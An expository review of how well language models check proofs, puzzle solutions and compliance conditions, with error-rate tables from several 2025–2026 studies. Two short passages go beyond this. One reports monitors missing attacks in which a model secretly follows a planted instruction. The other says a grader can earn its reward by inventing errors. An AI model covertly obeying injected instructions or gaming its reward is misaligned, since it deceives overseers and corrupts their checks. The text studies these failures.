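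The other objection was that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs of travellers cannot all cross in a boat for three, yet Apple counted each of these puzzles as a failure by the model. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests. On solvable river crossings, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves in smaller batches.

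The sharpness of the collapse can also mislead, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model makes errors at a constant rate per move and solves 80% of towers with seven disks. It would then solve about 64% with eight, 41% with nine, 17% with ten and 3% with eleven. Plotted against the number of disks, these results look like the sudden loss of an ability, although the model is equally accurate on every move. A constant error rate wouldn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles.

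All of this concerns producing a solution. A checker that receives the full list of moves has an easier task, since it only has to track the disks and confirm that each move is legal.

### Errors in written proofs

Developers now train models to check proofs. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, Shao and colleagues trained one model to grade written proofs and list their errors. A second model checked whether those errors were real, because a grader rewarded only for giving the right score can earn that reward while inventing errors. The grader's scores then helped train the model that wrote the proofs. The system reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That result measures the performance of the whole system, not how often the grader accepts a wrong proof.

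Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured this for eleven models and settings on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, which models had written and experts had marked. A proof counted as wrong only if it had an error that invalidated the whole argument. The error rates for six of the models were:

| Model | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
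| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

These rates are higher than one would expect on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues had a smaller model judge each proof several times and kept only the 888 on which its verdicts disagreed. The table still shows that two checkers can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the wrong proofs, while GPT-5.2 rejected a third of the correct ones.

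GPT-5.5 sometimes reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. It rejected 73% of the wrong proofs, but it also gave an explanation that matched the experts' analysis for only 55%. The difference matters to anyone who wants to repair the proof.

Kong and colleagues also trained a checker of their own, starting from a model with 35 billion parameters and using about 2,000 proofs marked by experts. Most of these proofs were wrong, and after training on them the checker rejected 43% of correct proofs. The team then added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired with the help of the experts' corrections, which cut false rejections to 19%. In the final version, the checker judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are positive. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the results were:

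| Checker | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4% | 23.9% |
| Trained model, one verdict | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| Trained model, eight verdicts | 15.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 20.0% | 36.8% |

With so few proofs, differences of several points could be due to chance, but training clearly helped. The network's size and architecture didn't need to change, which suggests that much of the original error came from how it was first trained.

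GPT-5.4 made fewer false acceptances in a test with different proofs. *FaithSieve* (2026) reports how it judged 350 olympiad proofs and 200 university-level proofs, first alone and then with a method that adds formal evidence:

| Proofs and method | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, GPT-5.4 alone | 8 of 197 (4%) | 33 of 153 (22%) |
| Olympiad, with formal evidence | 8 of 197 (4%) | 14 of 153 (9%) |
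| University, GPT-5.4 alone | 4 of 70 (6%) | 22 of 130 (17%) |
| University, with formal evidence | 6 of 70 (9%) | 9 of 130 (7%) |

The formal evidence more than halved false rejections but didn't reduce false acceptances. Finding the error in a proof was harder than recognizing that the proof was wrong. With the evidence, GPT-5.4 rejected 189 of the 197 wrong olympiad proofs but identified the first wrong step in only 146.

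Trained models make mistakes in checking even when every step follows explicit rules. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on judging proofs in a small formal language, a check that an ordinary program could do without error. Every model rejected correct proofs more often than it accepted wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs and GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of them, while Gemini 3.1 accepted no wrong proofs.

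Much less data exists for research mathematics. The benchmark in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses proofs that two or three mathematicians refereed, but it has only 16 of them, and only three are correct. A checker that wrongly rejects 60% of correct proofs would accept all three about 6% of the time.

### Checks of the wrong condition

A checker can also test the wrong condition, as with the delivery specification that let a van be overloaded. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) reports four small case studies of this problem, in mathematics, monitoring of model behaviour, medical diagnosis and programming. Yin traces every checking failure in them to the source of the condition, not to the component that tested it.

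In the mathematics study, a language model broke each problem into parts, and a conventional algebra program checked the results. The program passed all 42 of its tests, but the full system solved only 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time. The language model sometimes gave the program the wrong subproblem, and sometimes changed the answer after the parts had passed the program's checks.

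In another problem, 0 and 2 were both solutions, but the system proposed only 2. The program substituted 2 into the condition and approved the answer. Substitution can confirm that a proposed solution works, but not that the list of solutions is complete. The program found the omission when Yin had it solve the equation itself and compare its solutions with the system's answer.

The programming study had one similar case. A program passed its tests although it contained an error that a type checker could detect. Given the type checker's result, the model fixed the error in one round.

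These cases illustrate the problem, but they can't show how common it is. Yin alone built the systems and classified their failures, and the mathematics test had only 20 problems. The finding about the source of failures comes from these case studies, not from Yin's survey of 17 papers on checking language models.

An organisation also has to decide which rules a fixed program can check and which need judgement. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" requires interpretation. If a model wrongly leaves that decision to a program, the firm may certify compliance that nobody has assessed. Rhodes calls conditions that a program can check "decidable", by analogy with computability theory and not in the technical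 sense.

Rhodes asked four models from three laboratories to sort 832 such conditions. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but much less on laws and financial guidance, where they also erred in both directions. GPT-4o classed 74% of the program-checkable conditions as matters of judgement, while Llama 3.1 classed 37% of the conditions that needed judgement as program-checkable.

All four models overstated what a program could check in the rules of a working AI agent. Of the 24 conditions that needed judgement, GPT-4o classed 17 as checkable, Claude Sonnet 15, Llama 11 and Claude Opus 7. With so few cases, GPT-4o's 71% is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 85%. A language model produced the reference labels for these rules, so some apparent errors may be errors in the labels. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later classed 92% of the 24 as checkable, so the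 problem isn't confined to older models.

### Competing explanations for the errors

Different causes would leave different traces in an experiment:

| Suspected cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Complexity class | At equal length, one-pass checkers do worse on tasks outside TC0 than on similar tasks inside it, and written steps remove the difference |
| Length | Accuracy falls as the number of equally hard steps grows, and recovers when the checker receives the answer in short pieces |
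| Missing information | Accuracy rises when the checker receives one more relevant fact, with no extra computation |
| Ambiguous criteria | Experts disagree about the same items, and a clearer definition makes checkers more accurate as well as more consistent |
| Errors shared by author and checker | A checker accepts more wrong answers from models like itself than equally subtle ones from other models |

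Lists of swaps would make a good test of whether complexity class matters. Tracking four objects is in TC0, while tracking five is not if TC0 differs from NC1, and the two kinds of list look almost the same. Limited depth is unlikely to explain the errors on AdvancedMathBench, because the models could write up to 128,000 tokens before giving a verdict, which should be enough to check a proof of a few pages. GPT-4's trouble with colourings and DeepSeek-V3's with small formal proofs also suggest that depth is not the main cause of such errors.

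There is better evidence that length causes failures, mainly from tasks with many identical steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi. In a proof, length may matter because the checker has to compare distant parts of the argument. Of the 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted on AdvancedMathBench, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, and 25 had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. Kong and colleagues interpret these as failures to examine the argument as a whole. But they don't compare long proofs with short ones, so the role of length remains unclear.

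Missing information is the clearest cause of failure in some of Yin's cases. A monitor that read only a model's output caught just 60% of attacks in which the model secretly followed a planted instruction, because the output contained no trace of the instruction. A larger network reading the same output would have had the same difficulty, so the monitor needed a different source of information. The learner in the blocks example also lacks the one fact it needs to determine the answer.

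Ambiguous criteria probably explain many false rejections. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs on AdvancedMathBench, and in 94 of these cases it was stricter than the experts, for example in objecting to a conventional omission or a choice of notation. Instructions can change how strict a model is. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes one prompt for checking whether a solution is logically sound and has the right final answer, and another that requires a justification for every non-trivial claim. A proof that skips a routine step could reasonably pass under the first prompt and fail under the second.

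A clearer definition doesn't always help, though. When Rhodes gave the models a decision procedure with worked examples, their answers agreed with one another much more, but in one comparison their accuracy fell from 89% to 58%. So vague instructions were not the main problem for those rules.

The evidence that checkers repeat the same errors is stronger. If the eight verdicts of Kong and colleagues' trained checker had been independent, each with a 23% chance of accepting a wrong proof, all eight would have accepted fewer than one wrong proof in 100,000. In fact, all eight accepted 15% of the wrong proofs. Independent verdicts would also have rejected about 81% of the correct proofs, but the actual figure was 21%. The checker's errors evidently depend on the proof and vary little between attempts.

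A model that repeats a proof's error while checking it wouldn't necessarily have made that error itself. Across the eleven models and settings, those that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This would make sense if a model that doesn't know how to avoid an error also tends to overlook it. But Kong and colleagues don't report separately how each model judged its own proofs, which would test this explanation.

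Different models can also make the same mistakes. When all four of Rhodes's models classified a condition as checkable, they were right 97% of the time on laws and financial guidance but only 83% of the time on the agent's rules. Asking another model to confirm the classification didn't solve the problem, because it tended to make the same errors. Rhodes instead had a program written for each condition and tested it by changing the records it read. The program's verdict had to change when a relevant fact changed, but not when only the wording changed.
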